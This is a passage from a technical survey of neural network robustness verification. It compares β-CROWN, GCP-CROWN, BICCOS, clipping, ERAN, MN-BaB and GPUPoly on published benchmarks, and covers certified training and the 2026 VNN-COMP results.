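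With slope 0, the split leaves the bound at 2, and no unstable neuron remains to split. Xu and colleagues had already pointed out that branch and bound with a sound bounding method can be incomplete even after it has considered every case.

β-CROWN brings the constraint in through a multiplier. Since $-x_3$ is never negative in this case, adding $-\beta x_3$ with any $\beta \ge 0$ can only raise the expression:

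$$v \;\le\; x_1 + x_2 - \beta\,(x_1 + x_2) \;=\; (1 - \beta)(x_1 + x_2) \;\le\; 2\,|1 - \beta|$$

With β = 0 this is the old bound of 2, and with β = 1 it is 0. Every other non-negative β gives a correct bound, but a looser one than β = 1.

In general, let $S$ be a diagonal matrix with −1 for each neuron that the case fixes as on, +1 for each that it fixes as off, and 0 for the rest. Then every entry of $S^{(k)} y^{(k)}$ is at most 0 throughout the case, so adding non-negative multiples of these entries can only lower the margin's bound. CROWN's backward step gains one term:

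$$A^{(k-1)} = A^{(k)}\, W^{(k)}\, D^{(k-1)} + \beta^{(k-1)\top} S^{(k-1)}$$

At the input, the dual norm again turns the linear function into a number, and the verifier looks for

$$\max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1,\; \beta \ge 0} \; \Big[\, w(\alpha, \beta) \cdot x_0 + d(\alpha, \beta) - \varepsilon\, \|w(\alpha, \beta)\|_q \,\Big]$$

β-CROWN tunes α and β together by gradient steps and resets any negative β to 0. Wang and colleagues showed that, for fixed pre-activation bounds, this optimization is equivalent to the triangle linear program with the split constraints added. If no input satisfies all the constraints of a case, raising β can push the lower bound up without limit, so the verifier can discard the case.

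All the cases of one problem share the same weight matrices and differ only in $D$, $S$, α and β. A GPU can therefore stack their coefficient vectors and process many cases with one matrix multiplication per layer.

### What β-CROWN gained

The standard test is oval20, which has 100 robustness problems for each of the Base, Wide and Deep networks from the slope-tuning experiments, again with a one-hour limit. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, collected the published results. Each cell gives the average time, the average number of cases and the share of problems left unsolved:

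| Bounding method | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | 2,368 s; 1,021; 36% | 2,871 s; 813; 49% | 2,751 s; 401; 39% |
| Tuned slopes, no β | 695 s; 119,523; 17% | 496 s; 80,520; 9% | 106 s; 2,455; 1% |
| β-CROWN | 118 s; 208,018; 3% | 78 s; 116,913; 2% | 5.7 s; 41; 0% |

On Base, a case took roughly 2.3 seconds with linear programs and 0.6 milliseconds with β-CROWN. Wang and colleagues also tested a newer branching rule, which may account for some of the improvement over tuned slopes.

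Branch and bound is also useful when it doesn't finish. The lowest bound among all the cases so far is a sound lower bound for the whole problem, so a user can stop at any time. Wang and colleagues tried this on networks trained only on adversarial examples, which are hard to certify. On an MNIST network at ε = 0.3, β-CROWN reached 70.5% verified accuracy in 21 seconds per image. PRIMA reached 44.5% in 136 seconds, and SDP-FO, a verifier based on semidefinite programming, reached 43.4% in more than 20 hours. Attacks showed that no verifier could exceed 76.5%. On six CIFAR-10 networks, β-CROWN's lead over PRIMA was smaller, between 0.5 and 8.5 percentage points.

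In *β-CROWN*, the method's public code repository, even the CROWN group (Wang, Zhang and colleagues) recommends using a mixed-integer programming solver to bound hidden neurons in small fully connected networks.

### Choosing which neuron to split

Splitting $x_8$ in the small network would double the number of cases without changing the bound on $x_7$, which doesn't depend on $x_8$. In a large network, poor choices of which neuron to split repeat this waste many times. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) claims that the scalability of verification depends on this choice.

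The most careful rule, strong branching, computes the bounds of both halves for every candidate neuron, which takes too long on all but the smallest networks. BaBSR quickly estimates how much splitting each neuron would improve the bound. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes the few neurons that BaBSR ranks highest, runs bound propagation on both halves of each, and picks the best. Other researchers have trained a graph neural network to imitate strong branching, or have split the neuron that the most other ReLUs depend on.

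The verifier by Ferrari and colleagues uses joint constraints on several neurons. Each constraint has its own multiplier, which is large when the constraint strongly affects the bound. To choose which neuron to split, they score each neuron by how heavily it figures in the constraints with large multipliers. They then divide the score by the estimated amount of computation the split requires, because splitting an early neuron means recomputing the bounds of all later layers. On 100 CIFAR-10 images and a lightly regularised residual network, the verifier succeeded on 45 images with FSB, 47 with BaBSR, 51 with the new score and 55 with the new score adjusted for computation. On a more heavily regularised network with the same architecture, it verified between 63 and 67 images with all four rules.

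### Adding cuts

A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear inequality that every true behaviour of the network satisfies but some points of the relaxation violate. The joint inequality that gave $x_7 \le 2$ in the small network is a cut. When back-substitution uses it with a multiplier of ½, it proves the exact bound without any split.

GCP-CROWN (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extends the backward pass to arbitrary extra constraints, called cuts. A cut may combine neurons from different layers with the on/off variables of the mixed-integer encoding. β-CROWN is the special case in which the only cuts are splits. A commercial mixed-integer solver, with its own branching switched off, generates the cuts on the CPU while the GPU processes the cases, and every cut applies to all cases. GCP-CROWN takes the easiest cases first so that the hard ones can benefit from later, stronger cuts.

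GCP-CROWN solved every problem on oval20. On Base, it reduced β-CROWN's average number of cases from 208,018 to 2,581 and its average time from 118 seconds to 4. Three problems that β-CROWN left unsolved, each counted as an hour, account for about 108 seconds of its 118-second average, so the cuts mainly helped with a few very hard problems. On Deep, where β-CROWN was already fast, GCP-CROWN needed more cases, 111 instead of 41.

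The solver is the weak point. On networks with 14 to 32 million parameters it may find no cuts before time runs out. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, therefore learn cuts from finished cases, a method they call BICCOS. Let $a_i$ be 1 if neuron $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. Once the verifier has proved the property for the case in which neurons 1 and 2 are both off, any counterexample must have at least one of them on, so $a_1 + a_2 \ge 1$. For a finished case with a set $P$ of neurons on and a set $N$ off, the cut is

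$$\sum_{i \in P} a_i - \sum_{i \in N} a_i \;\le\; |P| - 1$$

This cut usually doesn't help within the same search. If the first split was on neuron 1, every case on the other side already has $a_1 = 1$ and so satisfies the cut. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten the cut by dropping the splits that contributed least to the bound and repeating the proof without them. If the proof still succeeds with neuron 2 alone, the cut becomes $a_2 \ge 1$, which does restrict the other side. BICCOS also builds several shallow search trees before the main search, because a cut from one tree can help in another.

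Zhou and colleagues tested the components of their method on ten sets of problems. Adding these extra trees to the basic method gained half a percentage point on two sets, changed nothing on four and lost up to 3.3 points on the rest, which doesn't support their claim that the trees boost performance significantly. Most of the benefit came from the shortened cuts, and on small networks from combining those cuts with the solver's.

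### Clipping the input region

β-CROWN could in principle tighten the bounds of hidden neurons after every split. In practice, implementations keep the hidden bounds from the start of the search, because there are far too many neurons to redo them in each case. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, found a cheaper way to update them, using linear inequalities that the verifier has already computed.

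Suppose the property to prove is $x_7 < 2.5$. DeepPoly's bound $x_7 \le x_1 + 2$ is too weak at $x_1 = 1$, but it settles every input with $x_1 < 0.5$. Only the box with $x_1$ in [0.5, 1] still matters. There, $x_3$ and $x_4$ range over [−0.5, 2], and the new upper lines give

$$x_7 \;\le\; 0.8\,(x_3 + 0.5) + 0.8\,(x_4 + 0.5) \;=\; 1.6\,x_1 + 0.8 \;\le\; 2.4$$

so the proof succeeds without a split. Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping. It shrinks the box by a closed formula and re-evaluates the stored linear bounds on it. On a network with three hidden layers, this took 0.3 seconds per case, compared with 10 seconds for a full new pass.

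Complete clipping keeps the inequality itself instead of a smaller box around what remains. To minimise a neuron's linear bound $a \cdot x + c$ subject to $g \cdot x + h \le 0$, it solves

$$\max_{\beta \ge 0} \;\Big[ (a + \beta g) \cdot x_0 + c + \beta h - \sum_j \varepsilon_j\, |a_j + \beta g_j| \Big]$$

where $\varepsilon_j$ is the half-width of the box in coordinate $j$. This is β-CROWN's idea applied to hidden neurons. The expression is concave and piecewise linear in β, with kinks only at $\beta = -a_j/g_j$, so sorting the kinks gives the exact maximum without gradient steps. In the example with $v$, the only kink is at β = 1. With several inequalities, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time.

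With input splitting, clipping had these effects on sets of problems from the annual verification competition:

| Problems | Cases: none / relaxed / complete | Time: none / relaxed / complete |
|---|---|---|
| Neural controllers (lsnc) | 142 million / 66 million / 5.3 million | 115 s / 98 s / 84 s |
| Collision avoidance (acasxu) | 7.2 million / 2.6 million / 1.5 million | 281 s / 150 s / 169 s |
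| Computer systems (nn4sys) | 4.4 million / 2.3 million / 2.1 million | 1,581 s / 1,166 s / 2,846 s |

Fewer cases don't always save time. Complete clipping cut the number of cases for the controllers by 96% but the running time by only about a quarter, and on nn4sys it was the slowest of the three. The times without clipping come from the competition's records, so the case counts are the safer comparison.

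Clipping also works with neuron splits, since each split gives a linear inequality on the input. Zhou and colleagues ran the methods on the same problems. The table shows the percentage proved:

| Problems | β-CROWN | Solver cuts | BICCOS | β-CROWN + clipping | BICCOS + clipping | Limit from attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 (30 problems) | 66.7 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 73.3 | 90.0 | 96.7 |
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 71.0 | 71.5 | 76.0 | 74.0 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
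| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix | 42.0 | 47.5 | 48.0 | 43.0 | 48.0 | 53.0 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 47.0 | 49.5 | 51.0 | 49.0 | 51.5 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5 | – | 60.5 | 63.0 | 65.5 | 84.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 67.5 | – | 69.0 | 70.0 | 72.0 | 78.5 |

Cuts helped most on the smaller networks, while clipping helped more than BICCOS on the two large sets at the bottom. Differences of one or two points deserve some caution, because the original BICCOS paper reported 54.5% on CNN-B-Adv, compared with 51.0% in this later run.

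### ERAN's route: mixed-integer programming

In its complete mode, ERAN leaves the case splitting to a commercial solver, giving it the whole network in the same mixed-integer encoding that RefineZono uses. DeepPoly or DeepZ supplies the pre-activation bounds. Tighter bounds make the problem easier to solve, partly because more neurons are then known to be stable and need no on/off variable.

The solver runs its own branch and bound on these variables. Fixing one at 0 or 1 is the same as splitting the ReLU. Each case takes much longer than in β-CROWN, but the solver often needs far fewer cases because of its cuts.

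This works well on small networks. On the collision-avoidance networks, ETH Zurich lists average times between 1.1 and 15.5 seconds for the four properties it checked on all 45 networks. It checked the other six properties on one network each, and the slowest took 111 seconds. For convolutional networks, ETH recommends PRIMA's partial encoding of the last layers instead, which makes verification incomplete.

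Even the partial encoding can be enough to decide every image. Ferrari and colleagues found that ERAN, using it with PRIMA's constraints, verified every image that attacks had failed to break on two MNIST convolutional networks. β-CROWN fell short of that by 1.6 and 0.9 percentage points. On the larger ConvSuper network, ERAN verified only 0.5% of images.

### MN-BaB: joint constraints inside branch and bound

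MN-BaB is ETH's verifier for such larger networks. It uses PRIMA's joint constraints but replaces the solver with a backward pass like β-CROWN's. Each joint constraint gets a multiplier γ, and gradient steps on a GPU tune α, β and γ together. The bounds for each case take longer to compute, but the search needs fewer cases.

Ferrari and colleagues tested the parts separately on the two residual networks that they had used to compare branching rules, with 100 images each and ε = 1/255:

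| Method | Lightly regularised | Heavily regularised |
|---|---|---|
| No splitting, single-neuron bounds | 30 | 58 |
| No splitting, joint constraints | 39 | 61 |
| BaBSR splitting, single-neuron bounds | 42 | 61 |
| BaBSR splitting, joint constraints | 47 | 63 |
| All of MN-BaB | 55 | 67 |
| β-CROWN | 52 | 67 |
| Limit from attack | 75 | 71 |

Joint constraints reduced the number of cases needed to prove the same bound by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The gain in verified images was much smaller. MN-BaB verified three more images than β-CROWN on one network and the same number on the other. On ConvSuper, MN-BaB verified 19.2% of images.

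### Why the number of cases can still explode

Suppose every split raises the lower bound by the same amount in both halves. If the first bound is 1 too low and each split gains 0.1, the search needs ten levels of splits and about 1,000 cases. If each split gains only 0.02, it needs fifty levels and about $10^{15}$ cases. Large networks tend to be like the second example, because the looseness comes from many unstable neurons and each split corrects only one. Ferrari and colleagues also trained a slightly deeper residual network, on which attacks failed for 70 of 100 images. MN-BaB verified 23 of those 70, and β-CROWN verified 18.

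Cuts, clipping and better branching rules all increase the gain per split. This changes the exponent, but growth is still exponential in the worst case, as expected for an NP-complete problem. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) likewise describes tighter bounds after each split as a way to limit the search tree's growth.

Verifying a small network can also require a huge number of cases when the input region is large. Zhou and colleagues verified the stability of a neural controller for a simulated quadrotor. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN did not finish the proof in three days. With complete clipping, the proof took 22 hours and 1.1 billion cases.

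## What limits the size of network that can be certified?

As a network grows, back-substitution needs more computation and memory, and its bounds usually get looser. Better software has greatly reduced the computation and memory needed, but how loose the bounds are depends mainly on how the network was trained.

### The cost of back-substitution

In a network with $L$ fully connected layers of $n$ neurons each, back-substitution bounds a neuron by carrying a row of $n$ coefficients towards the input. At each affine layer it multiplies this row by an $n \times n$ weight matrix, which takes $n^2$ multiplications, while a ReLU layer takes only $n$. One bound therefore takes at most about $n^2L$ operations.

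The network has $nL$ neurons. Each needs a lower and an upper bound, but on average only half the layers come before it, so the analysis takes about $n^3L^2$ operations, the figure given earlier for both CROWN and DeepPoly. Doubling the width multiplies the operations needed for the analysis by eight, but those needed to run the network by only four.

Interval arithmetic computes two limits per neuron from the previous layer alone, which takes about $2n^2L$ operations in total. At the other extreme, a verifier can solve two linear programs per neuron. An interior-point solver, a common type, typically needs tens of steps per program. Each step solves a system of linear equations, which takes roughly $n^3$ operations per layer when the layers are dense.

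| Method | Operations to bound every neuron | Six layers of 500 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | $2n^2L$ | 3 million |
| Back-substitution | $n^3L^2$ | 4.5 billion |
| Linear programs | $n^4L^2$ per solver step | 2 trillion per step |

Solvers can take shortcuts, so the last row is only a rough guide, but it is consistent with the 22 years of processor time that Salman and colleagues needed for their linear programs.

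### Why memory often runs out first

For a layer of 500 neurons, the matrix that holds all the neurons' rows has 250,000 entries and takes up one megabyte.

Convolutional layers are much larger. A layer with 32 × 32 positions and 64 channels has 65,536 neurons. A full matrix of coefficients between two such layers has 4.3 billion entries, which take 17 gigabytes at four bytes each. The GPU used to test GPUPoly, ETH's GPU version of DeepPoly, has 16 gigabytes of memory. The layer's weights take only about 150 kilobytes, because a convolution applies the same small filters at every position.

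The computation is more manageable. With 3 × 3 filters, taking all 65,536 rows back through one such layer needs about 2.5 trillion multiplications, which a GPU of that kind can do in about a second. According to *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, implementations built on standard matrix multiplication ran out of memory at around 170,000 neurons.

### How GPUPoly saves work

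GPUPoly first avoids storing zeros. A neuron in a convolutional layer depends only on a small window of the previous layer, which in turn depends on a slightly larger window of the layer before that. If the window is $W$ neurons wide, then going back through a layer with filters of width $f$ and stride $s$ (the distance the filter moves between positions) gives a window of width

$$(W - 1)\,s + f$$

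With 3 × 3 filters and stride 1, the window starts at width 1 and grows by 2 with each step. In the example layer, a neuron has 576 non-zero coefficients out of 65,536 after one step, and 7,744 after five. The reduction shrinks with depth, and after sixteen steps the window is wider than the image.

Each window's position is known in advance, so GPUPoly packs the coefficients into small dense matrices, which suit a GPU. DeepPoly's CPU version also skips zeros, but it stores a separate index with every coefficient, which makes parallel processing harder. In a residual network, GPUPoly processes each branch separately and adds the coefficients where the branches meet. If a matrix is still too large for memory, GPUPoly processes it a few rows at a time.

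Like Luna, it also avoids needless back-substitution for neurons that it already knows to be stable:

1. GPUPoly bounds every neuron with interval arithmetic.
2. At each ReLU layer, it copies only the rows of neurons that might be unstable into a smaller matrix.
3. It back-substitutes these rows, recomputes their bounds along the way, and drops a row as soon as its neuron proves stable.
4. It uses the new bounds to update the intervals of all later layers, then moves on to the next ReLU layer.

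In the small network, the intervals already show that $x_7$ is never negative, so GPUPoly can skip back-substitution for it.

The copying in step 2 also runs in parallel. Each row has its own GPU thread, which writes 1 if the row must continue and 0 if not. The running total of these numbers at each remaining row is that row's new position. For five rows marked 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, the totals are 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, so the first, fourth and fifth rows move to positions 1, 2 and 3.

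Parallel execution makes rounding harder to control, because the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In single precision, adding $2^{-24}$ to 1 and then subtracting 1 gives 0, while subtracting first gives $2^{-24}$. Like DeepPoly, GPUPoly stores each coefficient as an interval rounded outwards, but also widens the result of every sum enough to cover any order of addition. This doubles the memory needed and more than doubles the number of operations.

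### What GPUPoly certified

The tests used all 10,000 test images for the fully connected and convolutional networks, and the first 1,000 for the residual networks. The "proved" columns give shares of the correctly classified images. CROWN-IBP bounds hidden neurons with intervals and uses back-substitution only for the output.

| Network | Training | Neurons | ε | Classified correctly | Proved by CROWN-IBP | Proved by GPUPoly | GPUPoly's median time |
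|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6 × 500 | Normal | 3,010 | 8/255 | 98% | 0% | 74% | 9 ms |
| MNIST ConvSuper | Normal | 88,000 | 8/255 | 99% | 0% | 90% | 266 ms |
| MNIST ConvBig | DiffAI | 48,000 | 0.3 | 97% | 55% | 91% | 0.5 ms |
| CIFAR-10 6 × 500 | Normal | 3,010 | 1/500 | 56% | 0% | 81% | 8 ms |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge | DiffAI | 230,000 | 8/255 | 46% | 36% | 61% | 5 ms |
| CIFAR-10 IBP_large | CROWN-IBP | 230,000 | 8/255 | 45% | 72% | 73% | 4 ms |
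| CIFAR-10 ResNet18 | PGD | 558,000 | 1/500 | 82% | 0% | 79% | 397 s |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet18 | DiffAI | 558,000 | 8/255 | 37% | 37% | 72% | 17 ms |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet34 | DiffAI | 967,000 | 8/255 | 36% | 35% | 64% | 35 ms |

On six of the smaller networks, GPUPoly certified as many images as DeepPoly's CPU version, which took between 8 and 309 seconds per image. The median times imply that GPUPoly was roughly 900 to 1,900 times faster on normally trained networks and up to 68,000 times faster on DiffAI networks. For the normally trained networks, however, the figure in the paper's text is at most 250 times. Part of the speed-up comes from faster hardware.

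The 35 milliseconds for ResNet34, which has almost a million neurons, is a median. On networks trained for certification, a small number of images take orders of magnitude longer because early stopping fails for them. ResNet34's verified accuracy was only 23%, since the network misclassified 64% of the images.

### Why a bound can be computed and still prove nothing

Network size alone doesn't determine how tight the bounds are. CROWN-IBP took a fraction of a millisecond on the network with 3,010 neurons but certified no images. On ResNet34, which is over 300 times larger, it certified 35% of the correctly classified images.

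Intervals become loose because they allow every neuron in a layer to reach its worst value at the same time. If each neuron has 500 inputs with weights of about $\pm 1/\sqrt{500}$, an affine layer widens the intervals by a factor of about 22, and a ReLU layer roughly halves them. After five such pairs of layers, the intervals are more than 100,000 times wider.

Back-substitution avoids this error at affine layers but adds one at every unstable ReLU. At any input $x$, the linear lower bound falls short of the true margin by exactly

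$$\text{margin}(x) - \text{bound}(x) \;=\; \sum_i |a_i|\, g_i(x)$$

The sum is over the unstable neurons. $a_i$ is neuron $i$'s coefficient when back-substitution reaches it, and $g_i(x)$ is the distance between the neuron's true output and the line that replaced it. The formula for upper bounds is the same with the sign reversed. For $x_7$ at the input (1, 0), both lines are 0.5 too high, which explains the gap between the bound of 3 and the true value of 2.

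None of the terms can be negative, so the errors never cancel, and more unstable neurons mean more terms. Depth makes this worse, because loose bounds in one layer widen the gaps in the next and leave more of its neurons unstable.

The number of unstable neurons can change even when the network's function does not. A neuron with bounds [0, 4] simply passes on its input $x$. The expression

$$2 + \max(0, x - 2) - \max(0, 2 - x)$$

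has the same value but contains two unstable ReLUs, and DeepPoly's upper bound on it is $0.5x + 2$ instead of $x$. In their report on the 2026 verification competition, Ladner and colleagues describe a set of problems built on this principle. A program called ReluSplitter turns stable neurons into unstable ones without changing what the network computes, and this makes the original property harder to prove.

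The size of the input region also matters. The competition's largest network, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs, yet one verifier proved all 18 of the network's properties. Some of these properties allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most neurons in the early layers constant, while others allow every pixel to change.

### How training decides the outcome

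GPUPoly took a median of 397 seconds per image on a ResNet18 trained with PGD. On a network with the same architecture trained with DiffAI, it took a median of 17 milliseconds, over 20,000 times less, even though ε was about sixteen times larger.

PGD training does not penalize unstable neurons. Certified training, such as DiffAI, uses a verifier's bounds in the loss, which produces networks with tighter bounds. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* notes that these networks have relatively few unstable neurons. GPUPoly can therefore skip most back-substitution, and the neurons it does process add less error.

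The DiffAI network is certified for much larger changes than the PGD network, but it classified only 37% of images correctly, compared with 82% for the PGD network. Neither result is clearly better, because the more accurate PGD network is certified only for tiny changes.

The benefit also depends on the radius used in training. Two MNIST networks with 176,000 neurons each have names that suggest training radii of 0.2 and 0.4. GPUPoly certified 72% of the correctly classified images on the first network at ε = 0.258, while CROWN-IBP certified 41%. Both certified 95% on the second network at the larger radius of 0.3, though CROWN-IBP needs less computation.

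Certified training can cause a much smaller loss of accuracy on other tasks. Xu and colleagues used it on the LSTM that had been almost impossible to verify after normal training. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 79.4%, but verified accuracy with up to six synonym replacements rose to 76.6%.

### Loss fusion

Certified training has to compute bounds for every image at every training step, so it needs a method that takes very little compute. The usual choice is CROWN-IBP, whose backward pass carries only one row of coefficients for each class. auto_LiRPA runs this pass on a whole batch of images at once, as in ordinary PyTorch training.

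With many classes, even this takes too much memory. Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of 64 × 64 photographs, has 200 classes. For the example layer with 65,536 neurons, 200 rows take up 52 megabytes per image, or 5.2 gigabytes for a batch of 100. Training also has to keep such matrices for many layers to compute gradients.

Loss fusion, introduced by Xu and colleagues, replaces all these rows with one. Training only needs an upper bound on the loss, which is a single number:

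$$\text{loss} = \log \sum_i e^{-m_i}$$

Here $m_i$ is the margin over class $i$, and the correct class has margin 0. Earlier methods bounded each margin separately and inserted the results into this formula. Loss fusion treats the sum of exponentials as the network's output, replaces each exponential with its chord, and runs one backward pass. The amount of computation no longer grows with the number of classes and is proportional to the amount needed to run the network once.

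The fused bound can also be tighter. Suppose two rivals have margins $2 + x$ and $2 - x$, where $x$ lies in [−1, 1]. Each margin can fall to 1, so bounding them separately gives a loss of at most $\log(1 + 2e^{-1}) = 0.55$. But the two margins can't both be 1 at the same input. Loss fusion adds the two chords, so the $x$ terms cancel and the bound is 0.35, the exact maximum loss. Xu and colleagues proved that the fused bound is never looser, given the same bounds on the margins.

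They measured training time and memory on four GPUs, with batches of 256 images for CIFAR-10 and 100 for Tiny ImageNet:

| Dataset and network | Ordinary training | Certified, without fusion | Certified, with fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CNN-7 | 12 s; 4.4 GB | 56 s; 20.5 GB | 33 s; 10.3 GB |
| CIFAR-10, ResNeXt | 15 s; 4.7 GB | 133 s; 43.7 GB | 56 s; 18.6 GB |
| Tiny ImageNet, CNN-7 | 57 s; 4.2 GB | out of memory | 163 s; 10.6 GB |
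| Tiny ImageNet, WideResNet | 133 s; 10.9 GB | out of memory | 636 s; 39.1 GB |

The times are for one pass through the training data. Loss fusion also made certified training possible on a version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes and images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. But the resulting network classified only 16.2% of images correctly, and its verified accuracy at ε = 1/255 was 8.7%.

### Where the limit stood in 2026

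For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six networks with MTL-IBP, a method that combines a loss from attacks with a loss from interval bounds. All six are CNN-7s, which are convolutional networks with seven layers, and three are wider versions. He then ran α,β-CROWN with branch and bound on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report the results. The last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy to give an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

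| Dataset and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 | 35.92% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 | 30.17% |
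| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 | 32.36% |

In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 properties remained unresolved. These timeouts alone used about 35 days of computing time.

At ε = 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network has lower certified accuracy than the other network, but its true robust accuracy could be higher. The verifier is too slow to determine which is more robust. Greater width doesn't always cause more timeouts, since the two networks trained for ε = 8/255 had almost the same number. Training for the larger radius probably leaves fewer unstable neurons, but it lowers standard accuracy by about 27 points.

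Between Xu and colleagues' 2020 results and the 2026 results, the best verified accuracy rose from 15.9% to 28.4% on Tiny ImageNet. It rose only from 33.4% to 35.5% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, even though the 2026 figures come from a much stronger verifier.

The competition used 60 of these properties, ten per network, chosen to cover a range of difficulty. For each network, three of the ten had timed out in Kaulen's runs. With an average limit of six minutes per property, the most successful verifier resolved 38 of the 60, proving 27 and finding counterexamples for 11.

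## Which verifier proves more on the same networks?

On most of the ReLU networks that both groups have tested, β-CROWN proves more images robust than PRIMA, ERAN's strongest incomplete method, and usually takes less time. Its lead ranges from less than 1 percentage point to 26, depending on the network. The annual competition's newer benchmarks don't provide this comparison because ERAN no longer takes part.

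### PRIMA and β-CROWN on the same images

Both groups have tested their programs on two CIFAR-10 networks called CNN-A-Mix and CNN-B-Adv, with ε = 2/255. In the ERAN repository, SRI Lab, ETH Zurich lists PRIMA's results on 100 images that the β-CROWN group had used before, all of which the networks classify correctly. PRIMA's developers also published β-CROWN's results on these images. Wang and colleagues later ran both programs on 200 test images per network, counting misclassified images as failures. The table gives the share proved and the average time per image:

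| Network | Images | PRIMA | β-CROWN | Limit from attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Mix | 100 | 50% (21 s) | 43% (220 s) | 69% |
| CNN-A-Mix | 200 | 37.5% (34 s) | 41.5% (50 s) | 53% |
| CNN-B-Adv | 100 | 43% (260 s) | 46% (234 s) | 83% |
| CNN-B-Adv | 200 | 38% (344 s) | 46.5% (32 s) | 65% |

In the test with 100 images, PRIMA and β-CROWN each proved more images on one network, but in the test with 200, β-CROWN proved more on both. The tests are easier to compare if we count only the images that attack failed to break. On CNN-A-Mix, PRIMA proved 72% of these images in the first test and 71% in the second, while β-CROWN's share rose from 62% to 78%. On CNN-B-Adv, β-CROWN's share rose from 55% to 72% and its time fell from 234 seconds to 32, so the program had probably improved between the tests.

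Wang and colleagues noticed that PRIMA's published result for CNN-A-Mix was better than the one they got by running the same command, and they pointed to the different choice of images. The adjusted shares of 72% and 71% fit that explanation. With only 100 images and a success rate near 50%, the choice of images alone can easily shift a result by five points.

The running times are harder to compare. Wang and colleagues gave each verifier one GPU, but they gave β-CROWN one CPU and PRIMA 20. They stopped β-CROWN after about three minutes, whereas ERAN's recommended settings for CNN-B-Adv let the solver run for up to 500 seconds on the final mixed-integer program. The time limit matters more for β-CROWN because it is complete, meaning that it would settle every case if given enough time.

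Wang and colleagues also used nine networks from the ERAN repository, with the first 1,000 test images and the same values of ε as in the earlier PRIMA results:

| Network | PRIMA | β-CROWN | Limit from attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6 × 100 | 51.0% (159 s) | 69.9% (102 s) | 84.2% |
| MNIST 9 × 100 | 42.8% (301 s) | 62.0% (103 s) | 82.0% |
| MNIST 6 × 200 | 69.0% (224 s) | 77.4% (86 s) | 90.1% |
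| MNIST 9 × 200 | 62.4% (395 s) | 73.5% (95 s) | 91.1% |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 59.8% (42 s) | 72.7% (7 s) | 73.2% |
| MNIST ConvBig, DiffAI | 77.5% (11 s) | 79.3% (3 s) | 80.4% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, PGD | 44.6% (13 s) | 46.3% (7 s) | 48.1% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig, PGD | 48.3% (176 s) | 51.6% (15 s) | 55.0% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 24.8% (2 s) | 24.8% (2 s) | 24.8% |

β-CROWN leads by 8 to 19 points on the five normally trained networks and by at most about 3 on the others. Bound propagation doesn't deserve all the credit on the four fully connected networks. There, a mixed-integer solver used 80% of β-CROWN's time budget to tighten the bounds on hidden neurons before any splitting began.

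The attack in this test was also stronger than the one behind the ERAN repository's figures. On the CIFAR-10 ConvBig network, it lowered the upper bound on robust accuracy from 61.3% to 55.0%. About half of the images that had seemed robust but that PRIMA couldn't verify were therefore not robust.

ERAN's settings can reverse the result. In the tests by Ferrari and colleagues described earlier, ERAN's partial mixed-integer encoding matched the upper bound set by adversarial attacks on two MNIST convolutional networks, while β-CROWN fell slightly short. Ferrari and colleagues also report gains of up to 28% for MN-BaB, ETH's later verifier. This figure appears to be relative, since it matches the increase from 18 images with β-CROWN to 23 with MN-BaB on the deepest residual network they tested.

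In complete mode, ERAN and β-CROWN have both run on the oval20 problems, with a limit of one hour each. ERAN's results come from the 2020 competition, so the machines differ. Wang and colleagues also ran β-CROWN on a single CPU, which removes the advantage of the GPU:

| Network | ERAN | β-CROWN, one CPU | β-CROWN, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 806 s; 5% unsolved | 249 s; 4% | 118 s; 3% |
| Wide | 632 s; 9% unsolved | 178 s; 4% | 78 s; 2% |
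| Deep | 546 s; 0% unsolved | 47 s; 0% | 6 s; 0% |

Even on one CPU, β-CROWN was at least three times as fast as ERAN on average. The number of unsolved problems differed much less.

### How the competition scores a verifier

The annual competition, VNN-COMP, began in 2020. Its organizers run all the tools on rented cloud machines of equal cost. A team can choose a machine with 64 processor cores and no GPU, or one with 32 cores and a GPU. The scoring described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) stayed the same in 2026. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, nothing for a timeout or an "unknown", and −150 for a wrong answer. Fast answers earned extra points before 2025 but no longer do.

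The organisers group problems into benchmarks, such as 200 images for one image classifier. If a tool collects $P_b$ points on benchmark $b$, its total score is

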